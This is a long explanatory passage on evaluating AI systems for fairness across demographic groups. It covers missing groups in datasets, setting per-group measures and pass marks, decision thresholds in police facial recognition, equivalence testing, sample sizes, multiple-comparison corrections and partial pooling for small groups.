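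Counting the data won't reveal a group that the categories leave out. To find one, the tester has to read the form that produced the records, see which options it offered and who chose between them, and compare those options with the list of groups. Tracing a sample of the "other" entries back to the original records is also worthwhile, as is asking whether anyone deleted the records of people who didn't fit. Alderman and colleagues mention datasets from which patients disappeared because they were neither "male" nor "female".

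Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, checked six public datasets of echocardiograms (heart ultrasounds). None identified gender-diverse patients, such as transgender or intersex people. The researchers could find race or ethnicity for only three of the datasets. For one of those they had to obtain better records, and for another they linked the scans to hospital data. American Indian and Pacific Islander patients each made up less than 2% of every set of patients.

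The TMED-2 dataset, from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, had the better records. Earlier reports on it had put some patients under "other". When Feeney and colleagues checked the health records, they found that most of these patients were Asian or had no recorded race. Even "Asian" may be too broad, since South Asians have a higher risk of heart disease than Asians as a whole.

Better labels made it clear how few cases some groups had. TMED-2 has 599 scans with an expert's diagnosis of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Of these, 505 came from white patients, 43 from Asian patients, 27 from Black patients and 17 from Latino patients. Only two of those 17 showed the early stage of the disease.

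Feeney and colleagues then tested two published models on the dataset's three standard test sets, each of which had four or five scans from Black patients. One model's accuracy, averaged across the three possible diagnoses, was 74% for white patients, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from 63% to 84%. For Black patients it was 63%, with an interval from 0% to 100%. The other model's results for Latino patients were just as uninformative. In two of the test sets it ranked every diseased scan above every healthy one, and in the third, which had three Latino patients' scans, it did the reverse.

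The researchers concluded that there was insufficient evidence that the models worked for these groups. That conclusion is right, because the data could not show whether the models worked well or poorly for Black patients. Waiting for more patients at the same hospital would be slow, since at the same proportions it would take about 3,500 scans to get 100 from Latino patients.

### Four ways to fill a hole

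Barocas and colleagues compare four ways to build a test set. They differ in cost, in whether people can consent, and in how strong a conclusion the data can support:

| Source of data | Time and money | Consent | Strength of conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse an existing dataset | Least | The tester can rarely contact the people in it | Usually exploratory |
| Scrape the web | More time than reuse; cost varies | A licence often comes from the photographer, not the person shown | Mostly exploratory, but the tester can pick sources that cover the group |
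| Take data from the place of use | Varies | The tester can sometimes contact people | Realistic, but usually exploratory, and small groups stay small |
| Collect data anew | Most by far | The tester can ask people, pay them and let them describe themselves | Best for confirmatory tests |

An old dataset may not match the conditions of the new use. For example, its photographs may not match the light at a workplace door. Data collected where the system is used avoid this problem, and only they can show what happened to people who have already encountered the system. But they make it hard to separate the causes of failure, because the tester can't control the lighting, the noise or anything else that differs between groups.

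Testers who collect new data can control whom it includes, but the collection method can itself exclude people. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many people with disabilities couldn't record and upload the video or speech samples that might have improved systems for them.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) shows what collecting new test data involves. The dataset, Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants agreed to specific uses of their images, including the processing of biometric data, and described their own pronouns and ancestry. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as it can. Contractors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment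 to people in the images was 12 times that. Of 27 earlier datasets used for fairness tests, only four mentioned consent, and the creators of seven had withdrawn them.

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept roughly a third of them. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total is about $74 per image kept, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years.

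FHIBE still has gaps. Its participants are aged 18 to 75, so testers can't use it to check how a system works for children or for people over 75. Participants could report a disability, but Sony publishes only the totals to protect their privacy, so outside testers can't break results down by disability. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. Since most participants supplied several images, nine images may show only one or two people.

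People who submit their own pictures also tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, which probably helps explain why many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped images. The choice of dataset can reverse a result. Person-detection software was more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET, another dataset. For one of the detectors, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone among images in which most of the body was visible. Their detailed labels made this check possible, and many cheaper datasets lack them.

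Few testers need a whole new dataset. For the speech-to-text tool, a company could use its clinic recordings for the groups they cover well and pay volunteers to make the 48 missing recordings of older patients with interpreters. It should also record some younger patients with interpreters in the same way, because clearer sound in the new recordings could otherwise hide a real difference in accuracy between the age groups.

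### Documenting the gaps

Gaps in a dataset are easier to find when the people who built it have described them. In medicine, a project called STANDING Together, run by Alderman and colleagues, has set out what such a description should contain. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and after several rounds of voting the project produced 29 recommendations, 18 for those who build health datasets and 11 for those who use them.

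Several of them deal directly with missing groups. The builders of a dataset should:

- state which groups it contains, which are known to be missing, and why
- explain how they recorded people's traits, and report the proportions marked "unknown", "other" and "prefer not to say"
- describe how missing data differ between groups
- say whom the method of collection may have excluded, such as people without access to a certain clinic or speakers of languages in which there was no questionnaire.

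Developers who use the data should name the groups at risk in advance, report performance and its uncertainty for each group, and say where they lacked the data to do so. They should write down how they will monitor and reduce the risks for groups whose results are uncertain.

The recommendations are voluntary, and Alderman and colleagues want written answers to them, not ticked boxes. *Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025) reports that medical device regulators in Britain and Australia have acknowledged the recommendations, but that following them in full may be expensive and there is a lack of tools to help. Laws helped write the recommendations, so this assessment comes from a supporter. A thorough description of a dataset doesn't add patients to it, but a tester can use the description to find gaps before relying on the data, and to stop a developer from presenting an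 overall score as evidence for everyone.

### What to claim when the hole remains

If the tester can't fill a gap in the test data, they should report the number of cases and state that performance for the group is unknown. For example, they could write, "We tested 12 recordings of patients aged 65 or over who used an interpreter, which is too few to judge how well the tool works for them." Writing "We found no difference for older patients with interpreters" would be misleading, because such a small test could easily miss a large difference. If group labels are missing, the tester can report the lowest accuracy the group could have, given the overall result, and state the source for the group's share of the data.

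The approval should then match the evidence. Medical device regulators usually require manufacturers to specify a product's intended population, and Alderman and colleagues recommend that the test data represent that population. If the data don't, the manufacturer can narrow the intended use. The speech-to-text tool could be approved for patients who speak directly to the doctor and for those under 65 who use an interpreter, if it passed for both groups. For older patients with interpreters, the clinic would keep writing notes by hand until somebody had tested the tool on more of them.

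Such a limit works only if staff can tell whom it covers. A receptionist knows who has booked an interpreter, but a court clerk can't reliably tell who speaks a particular dialect and shouldn't have to guess from a witness's race. In that case it is better to restrict the use for everyone, for example by letting the tool produce a searchable draft but not the official record. People excluded from a useful tool may wait longer or get a poorer service, so the approval should state what they will get instead, who will collect the missing cases, and by when.

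## Setting the measure and the pass mark for each group

Once the test data cover a group, the tester has to decide what result would be good enough for it. The written rule should be exact enough that a stranger could compare it with the results and say whether the system passed. "The tool should work well for all patients" is too vague for that. A better rule is "At most 10% of notes may omit or change a symptom, a drug or a dose, both for patients who speak directly and for patients who use an interpreter." It names a measure (the share of notes with such an error) and a pass mark (the limit each group's share must meet, here 10%).

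### From the harm to the error

The measure should follow from the harm the tester wrote in the grid. In the clinic, the worry was that a note would omit a symptom and delay treatment. Word error rate is a poor measure of this because it counts every word alike, so dropping the "no" from "no chest pain" counts the same as dropping an "um". The number of notes with a serious error is much closer to the harm, though it takes longer to measure because a clinician has to compare each note with the recording.

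When a workplace door uses face recognition, admitting a stranger (a false positive) harms the employer, and turning away an employee (a false negative) harms the employee. Suppose employees make 900 attempts to get in, and strangers make 100. System X turns away nine employees and admits one stranger, while system Y turns away one employee and admits nine strangers. Both are right 99% of the time, but X's false negative and false positive rates are both 1%, while Y's are about 0.1% and 9%. The employer therefore has reason to prefer X, and employees have reason to prefer Y.

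Testing for only one kind of error can miss a difference between groups. Essex Police's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026) describes two studies of an algorithm for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. Neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentified people, but both found disparities in its ability to identify people correctly.

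It is also better to report error rates than success rates. Barocas and colleagues cite a report by the US standards agency NIST, which warns that readers hardly notice differences between numbers close to 100, a "high-nineties" effect. If a door recognises 99% of employees in one group and 98% in another, its false negative rates are 1% and 2%, so it turns away employees in the second group twice as often.

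### Differences and ratios

Barocas and colleagues give an example in which the false negative rate is 0.01 for women and 0.10 for non-binary people. The absolute gap is nine percentage points (0.10 − 0.01). The relative gap is 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, so a non-binary person is ten times as likely to suffer the error. Comparing success rates makes the gap look much smaller, because 0.99 / 0.90 is only 1.1.

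A difference or a ratio can mislead on its own. Rates of 0.41 and 0.50 differ by 0.09, but their ratio is only 1.2. Rates of 1 in 100,000 and 10 in 100,000 have a ratio of ten, but the difference is only nine people in 100,000. It makes sense to report both and say which one the pass mark uses.

With more than two groups, the rule must also specify which figures to compare. The biometric testing standard from two international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2024), includes a method that divides the largest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For rates of 1%, 2% and 4%, the geometric mean is 2% (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), so the worst rate is twice the mean. The method fails if any group has no errors, because the mean is then zero. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, by Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), reports that fairness research usually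 compares each group with the overall result. This can make the gap between groups look small. If two groups of equal size have error rates of 4% and 12%, each is four percentage points from the overall rate of 8%, but they are eight points apart.

### Four kinds of pass mark

A floor is the lowest performance allowed for any group. If the measure is an error rate, the floor is the highest rate allowed. A gap limit is the largest difference allowed between groups. A tester can also require the system to do better than current human practice for every group. A non-inferiority margin, an idea from drug trials, is less demanding because it allows the new system to be worse than current practice by up to a set amount.

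These rules can give different verdicts on the same figures. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes for each combination of patient group and method, and finds these shares of notes with a serious error:

| | Patients who speak directly | Patients who use an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician writes the note | 6% | 9% |
| Tool drafts the note | 3% | 8% |

| Rule | Requirement | Verdict on the tool |
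|---|---|---|
| Floor | At most 10% of notes wrong in each group | Pass, since the worst rate is 8% |
| Gap limit | Groups at most 3 points apart | Fail, since they are 5 points apart |
| Better than current practice | The data show fewer errors than clinicians make, in each group | Fail, since the advantage for patients with interpreters could be due to chance |
| Non-inferiority margin | The data rule out the tool being more than 2 points worse than clinicians, in each group | Pass |

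The last two verdicts depend on confidence intervals. For patients with interpreters, the tool's error rate is one point lower than the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 3.4 points lower to 1.4 points higher. The interval includes zero, so the clinic can't be confident that the tool is better for these patients. But the upper end is below the two-point margin, so the tool meets that requirement. For patients who speak directly, the tool meets both requirements easily.

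Each rule has a weakness. A gap limit doesn't account for the level of performance, so a tool that gets 40% of notes wrong in one group and 41% in the other would pass. A floor permits large gaps as long as every group clears it. A comparison with current practice is realistic, because a clinic that rejects the tool will go on using clinicians' notes. But it can preserve an existing injustice. If clinicians already got 30% of the notes wrong for patients with interpreters, a tool that got 28% wrong could pass. It is sensible to combine a floor for every group, a comparison with current practice, and a gap limit that, if exceeded, at least requires the developer to investigate.

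The pass mark shouldn't get easier as a group gets smaller, whatever rule sets it. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population would pass even if the system were wrong about every member. The rule also favours developers who collect less data on a group. Suppose accuracy is 85% overall and 15% for one group. If the group supplies 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007 and the system passes. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 and the same system fails.

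### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

The clinic's tool failed the gap limit because its error rate was 3% for patients who speak directly and 8% for patients with interpreters. If an update raised the first rate to 6% and left the second unchanged, the gap would shrink to two points and the tool would pass. Yet no patients would be better off, and 30 more in every 1,000 who speak directly would get a faulty note. The tool would also still meet the floor, because both rates would be below 10%.

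A developer might never plan such a change but could still end up choosing it by picking whichever version has the smallest gap. The remedy is to also require that no group's error rate rise by more than a stated amount from one version to the next. This condition suits services that can improve for everyone. It is less suited to allocating something scarce, such as interview places, because giving one group more means giving another group fewer.

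Some measures even reward deliberate mistakes. Himmelreich and colleagues give the example of statistical parity, which requires a system to give positive results to the same share of each group. Suppose 30 of 100 people in group A have a disease and 10 of 100 in group B do. A system that identified every patient correctly would fail. To pass, it would have to miss sick people in group A, flag healthy people in group B, or both. Evaluators can check any proposed measure by working out what score a system without errors would get.

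### The decision threshold

A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lets in fewer strangers and turns away more employees, and the effect can differ between groups. Here are invented error rates for one system at a workplace door:

| Threshold | Strangers admitted, group A | Strangers admitted, group B | Employees turned away, group A | Employees turned away, group B |
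|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% | 2% |
| 70 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3% | 8% |

If the rule is that the door may admit at most 0.5% of strangers from any group, the system fails at a threshold of 60 and passes at 70. If the rule is that the rates for employees may differ by at most three points, the results are reversed. A result therefore applies only to a model at a particular threshold, and the pass mark has to include the threshold that the operator will use.

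The test should also use the same threshold for every group if the system will do so in use. In *Biometric Update*'s "NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar", NIST's Patrick Grother criticises the common practice of comparing how often systems miss true matches at a fixed rate of false matches. Fixing that rate hides differences in false matches between groups. He recommends reporting both errors at a fixed threshold.

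British police forces have disputed a threshold of this kind in the face recognition system they use to compare pictures of suspects with some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced potential matches had fallen from 56% to 14%.

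That fall doesn't show how many real suspects the forces lost, because a potential match can be the wrong person. Judging the system by its number of leads rewards false positives. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a later test uses a better measure, which is how often the algorithm returns the right person when that person is in the database. At the setting the police used, it did so in over 99% of searches. But this figure leaves out false positives. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, the false positive rate at a lower setting was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which setting was in use, so the public could not work out which error rates applied.

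### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says the police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". This claim is hard to interpret without knowing how large a difference the test could have missed. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* describes one system as having settings with no statistically significant differences between groups, and makes the stronger claim that two others have "no demographic performance variation".

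A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the groups' true rates were equal. With few cases, even a large difference may not be surprising. Suppose the clinic had checked only 100 of the tool's notes from each group and found three errors for patients who speak directly and eight for patients with interpreters. The difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 11 points. With 1,000 notes from each group and the same error rates, the interval runs from 3 to 7 points and the difference is clearly significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines a violation of statistical parity as a significant departure from equality. If a tester applied that definition to error rates, the tool would pass with 100 notes per group and fail with 1,000, even though its error rates were the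 same in both tests.

An equivalence test assumes that the groups differ by enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The tester first chooses the largest difference that is too small to matter, such as three points in either direction, and then calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If the whole interval lies within three points of zero, the groups are equivalent for this purpose. If the whole interval lies outside that band, the difference matters. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Equivalence tests often use a 90% interval, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level; a 95% interval is stricter.

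In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) applied this method to their own company's product, which helps US health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay. The product either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer. They compared its output with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and set a margin of five points. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the interval for the difference, −1.7 to 0.7 points, was well inside the margin.

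The records allowed a comparison by race for only 920 cases. The error rate was 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients (p = 0.80). The high p-value does not prove equal treatment, because the test had only a 51% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The interval was just inside the margin, but crossed it once the researchers adjusted for the guidelines that applied to each case and for another trait, such as age. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly called the result inconclusive.

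The five-point margin is too generous. When one group's error rate is 6%, it allows the other group's rate to reach 11%, nearly twice as high. The measure also adds together two kinds of error that harm different parties. A false approval costs the insurer money, while an unnecessary referral to a reviewer can delay a patient's treatment. Two groups could have the same total even if one suffered nearly all the delays.

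A floor raises the same question about the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist's test, which passes a system unless the data show that some group is below the floor, and a pessimist's test, which passes it only if the data show that every group is above it. With eight faulty notes out of 100, the true error rate for patients with interpreters could plausibly range from about 4% to 12%. The tool would pass an optimist's test with a limit of 10% and fail a pessimist's. With 80 faulty notes out of 1,000, the upper end of the range falls to 9.4%, and the tool would pass both. The optimist's test is dangerous for small groups, since even four faulty notes out of 20 would not fail the tool. Where an error can cause serious harm, the developer should have to meet the pessimist's test.

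### Microsoft's standard

Company standards can require product teams to set such marks. Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) required teams to identify groups at risk of worse service, including intersectional groups. For each measure, teams had to document "any target minimum performance level for all groups" and the largest acceptable difference between groups, in absolute or relative terms. The word "any" seems to make the minimum optional, while the limit on the difference is compulsory. For systems that help allocate things such as jobs, loans or housing, the standard required only a limit on the difference between the rates at which groups receive them, and in both cases teams chose all the numbers themselves.

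A system that missed its pass marks could still go on sale. The team had to reconsider the design, document any "justifiable factors" behind the shortfall, such as background noise, and tell customers which groups might get worse service. This helps customers, but knowing that ward noise caused an error in a patient's note doesn't make the patient safer. A clinic that buys such a product should set its own minimum standard and refuse to use the tool for any group for which it doesn't meet that standard.

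Microsoft has since rebuilt the standard. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes separate chapters for developing and deploying AI, with core requirements and others for particular scenarios. The 2022 fairness rules are still a good example of how to write such criteria, but Microsoft's teams may now follow different ones.

Other schemes require less. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), which sets out the rules of an industry certification programme, lists testing for differences between demographic groups as optional.

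### Who should set the mark

In the police case, forces that wanted more leads got the threshold lowered, and the people the system might wrongly match had no say. A developer or operator who sets the pass mark alone has a similar conflict of interest. It is better to involve, for each kind of error, someone who would suffer from it. Microsoft's 2022 standard recommended consulting members of the affected groups but did not require it.

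People can judge a proposed pass mark more easily if it is stated as a number of cases. The clinic could tell patients who use interpreters that, out of every 1,000 of them, 80 would get a seriously faulty note from the tool and 90 would from a clinician. It could then ask how many they would accept, and what they would want the clinic to do for the 80. If the parties disagree, whoever is responsible for patients' safety should decide and publish the reasons, along with the numbers the others proposed.

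The pass mark should be based on what the use requires, even if no current system can reach it. Saxena and colleagues reviewed 774 examples of AI in use and traced many harms to a mismatch between the performance a task needs and the performance developers can realistically achieve. Lowering the mark to the level a model can reach hides that mismatch.

The exact pass mark is arbitrary, since nothing special happens between an error rate of 10% and one of 11%, and another clinic could reasonably choose 8%. But someone still has to decide whether to release the system, and without a mark they will decide after seeing the results, when it is easy to call almost any figure acceptable. A mark chosen for a stated reason, such as matching the clinicians' own error rate, also gives critics something definite to dispute.

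A pass mark can change when the reasons for it change. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST tightened its proposed limit on false matches from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 because the technology had improved and NIST wanted to align with other standards. A tester can show how much the verdict depends on the exact mark by also reporting the verdict at nearby marks. On the clinic's 1,000 notes, the tool would pass the pessimist's test at 10% and fail it at 9%, so anyone who thinks the limit should be 9% can see that they should reject the tool.

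## Getting reliable figures for small groups

A pass mark is useful only if testers can measure a system's performance for a group precisely enough to tell whether it passes. If a system gets 20 of a group's 25 test cases right, its measured accuracy is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 91%. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true accuracy for the group.

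The interval comes from the Wilson formula. For an observed share p, n cases and z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 20 right out of 25, the centre is 76.0% and the half-width is 15.1 points.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 64% to 96% here. It works badly in small samples. If the system gets all 25 cases right, the simpler interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the system is certain never to err. The Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried both on simulated test results. Even with 100 cases, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

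These formulas assume that the cases are independent, and ten recordings of one speaker are not, so it is safer to count people than recordings. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the comparison of five commercial speech recognisers, which used 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate ones. But when they first averaged the results for each speaker, the intervals widened and that evidence disappeared.

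### How many cases a group needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if it exists. To have 80% power to detect a difference between true accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. For 90% against 80%, that is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 per group. With 50 per group, the test would detect the difference only about 29% of the time. For 90% against 85%, each group needs about 680 cases. Adding cases to the larger group helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited cases from a group at 90%, the formula requires about 125 from the group at 80%.

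Only actual positives count toward a false negative rate. If one in ten patients in a group has a disease, a tester who needs 200 sick patients from that group must find about 2,000 of its patients.

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a way to calculate how extreme the results for a group of a given size must be to count as evidence of a disparity. Suppose a system rejects half of all applicants. If it rejects all four members of a group, that could still be chance, since the probability of four rejections without any disparity is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

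Even a very large dataset can have too few records from small groups to give reliable figures for them. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) used records of more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions to test whether one of two models that predict death in hospital ranked patients by risk much better than the other in any of 158 groups listed in advance. About 50,650 admissions were available for the comparison. Adu Bonsu could calculate a required size for 156 of the groups, and 57 of those were large enough. These 57 included 75% of the groups defined by one trait, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three.

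Nine groups showed a difference clearly above the minimum that Adu Bonsu had set, but only one of them, the 3,386 patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough to support a conclusion. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over scored highest on the study's index, which combines the models' disagreement with the death rate, but there were only 581 of them. The study measured disagreement between two models, so it doesn't show that either model fails cardiac patients. Significant results in tiny groups also call for caution, because in the study's simulations with 25 patients and no true difference, the method reported a difference 61% of the time.

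### Sampling more people from small groups

The most direct remedy is stratified sampling, in which the tester chooses how many cases to test from each group and draws them at random from that group. If 5% of a clinic's patients use an interpreter, a simple random sample needs about 4,000 patients to include 200 of them. A stratified sample needs 400, with 200 from each group. To get an overall score, the tester must then weight each group by its real share of patients. If accuracy is 90% for patients who speak directly and 80% for those who use an interpreter, the overall figure is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 80% = 89.5%. The unweighted average would be 85%.

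In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) built a chest X-ray test set of 1,757 images. They drew 35 positive cases for each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, or all the available cases when a group had fewer than 35 for a label.

Selecting cases at random within each group matters as much as how many are selected. Cases that reach a human reviewer because somebody complained are not a random sample, and collecting more of them doesn't fix that. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) showed this with chatbot responses that users had rated. Kawano, Li and Parker sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed them as if the sample were random. The error in estimated average satisfaction persisted as the sample grew, and the intervals contained the true value far less often than they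 should have.

### Gaps that arise by chance

Small groups also make the gap between the best and worst results look too large. Take ten groups of 50 cases, and suppose the system's true accuracy is 90% for all of them. Chance alone gives each group's result a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 4.2 points.

The highest and lowest of ten such results differ on average by about 3.08 standard errors, or 13 points. With two groups the average difference is about 5 points, and with 20 it is about 16. A developer who reports only the largest gap will therefore tend to look worse the more groups it tests.

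Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of the differences between groups and found that all of them exaggerate. For one of the six, the variance of the groups' results, there is a simple correction:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of p(1 − p)/n across the groups

Suppose the ten groups score 96, 94, 94, 92, 90, 90, 90, 88, 84 and 82%. The squared distances from the mean of 90 add up to 176, so the observed variance is 176 / 9 = 19.6. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 17.6 leaves about 1.9. If the result is negative, the tester reports zero. Here, the subtraction lowers the standard deviation between groups from 4.4 points to 1.4, so nearly all the observed variation could be noise.

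This does not correct the gap between the best and worst groups, which is 14 points here. A tester can judge that gap by shuffling the group labels among the cases several thousand times and counting how often the shuffled data produce a gap at least as large. Chance alone produces a gap of about 13 points on average, so a gap of 14 could easily be due to chance.

The corrected variance also needs a confidence interval, but the usual method, the bootstrap, exaggerates the variance again. It draws new samples, with replacement, from each group's existing cases, which adds a second layer of sampling noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the original correction from each bootstrap result. They simulated 100 groups with about 50 cases each and no true differences. Intervals corrected once never contained the true variance of zero, while those corrected twice contained it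 more than 99% of the time. On US census data, a model that predicts who earns over $50,000 seemed to differ clearly by race and by age in how many high earners it found. After the double correction, the intervals for these differences included zero.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who compares 20 groups with the rest, each at the 5% level, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false alarm if no group really differs and the tests are independent. The standard corrections set a stricter limit on the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups were really equal. Suppose ten comparisons give these five lowest p-values, and the other five are all above 0.05:

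| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and flags one group here.
- Holm divides by the number of comparisons still left, working down from the lowest p-value and stopping at the first failure. It flags two groups.
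- Benjamini-Hochberg multiplies 0.05 by the rank and divides by the number of comparisons. It finds the lowest row where the p-value is within its limit, and flags that row and everything above it, which makes four groups.

Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg allows more false alarms but keeps their expected share among the flagged groups at or below 5%, as long as the tests are independent or related in certain ways. It works well for choosing groups to investigate further, while Holm is better for a public claim that a system works worse for a particular group. Every correction reduces statistical power. With 20 comparisons, Bonferroni raises the number of cases needed to detect a difference between 80% and 90% from about 200 per group to about 370.

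A test that requires a system to be above the floor for every group doesn't need these corrections. If the system must pass a separate test at the 5% level for each group, the chance of wrongly passing one that is below the floor for some group is at most 5%. With more groups, the greater risk is that a good system fails by chance, and larger samples reduce that risk.

Sutariya and Petersen's meval, a free software toolbox for medical imaging, automates much of this work. It calculates Wilson intervals for measures such as accuracy, tests differences by shuffling, and applies Holm's correction. To limit the number of tests, it compares each group with people who differ on every trait that defines it. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This leaves out older women and younger men, so a difference could be due to age, sex or both. Users can also set a minimum group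 size, below which the toolbox skips a group. Those who do should list the skipped groups in the report.

### Borrowing from related groups

When a tester can't collect more cases, partial pooling can make better use of those available. It mixes a small group's own result with the average of all groups:

pooled estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the true variance between groups, and σ² is the sampling variance of the group's own result. The tester can estimate τ² with a correction like that of Lum and colleagues. A small group has a large σ², so its estimate moves further towards the average.

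The group with 20 right out of 25 scored 80%. In this example, the assumed average across groups is 90% and the assumed true standard deviation between groups is 5 points. Twenty-five cases are too few to estimate σ² well, so the tester calculates it from the 90% average, which gives σ = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 25) = 6 points and w = 5² / (5² + 6²) = 0.41. The pooled estimate is 0.41 × 80% + 0.59 × 90% = 85.9%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 93%. With 400 cases and the same 80% result, w would be 0.92 and the estimate would be 80.8%.

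This version treats all other groups as equally informative. Herlihy and colleagues let a group borrow more from those that share its traits, so that older Hispanic women borrow from other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. Their model predicts each group's result from a common starting value θ₀ plus a set of effects θ. There is an effect for each trait, one for each exact combination of traits, and others for facts such as the group's average number of earlier hospital visits. They choose the values that minimise

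Σ (predicted result − observed result)² / σ² + λ × Σ |θ|

The first sum runs over the groups and gives less weight to noisy results. The second adds up the sizes of the effects, which discourages effects that do little to improve the fit. With λ = 0, every group keeps its own result, and with a very large λ, all groups get the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues pick λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to nine-tenths of the data and checks it on the rest.

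The method was tested on 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients in the United States. The full data gave the true figure for each group, and the method was applied to samples of 5,000, divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and one had six. The method's estimates were much closer to the truth than figures calculated from each group alone, with the largest gains in groups of 25 or fewer. Confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the truth about as often as they should. Simpler pooling, like the calculation above, was about as accurate, but the regression can also use other information about the groups.

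*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that assumes a group's result is the sum of a shared effect, an effect for each trait and an effect specific to that group. The method estimates how much each kind of effect varies by minimising a formula for the expected error, so it doesn't have to hold back any data. It can also combine results from several customers of the same AI model, who need to share only each group's average and number of cases. In a test on census data from 50 US states and territories, sharing typically halved the error compared with using each group's own result, but it made the estimates worse in two of the 50.

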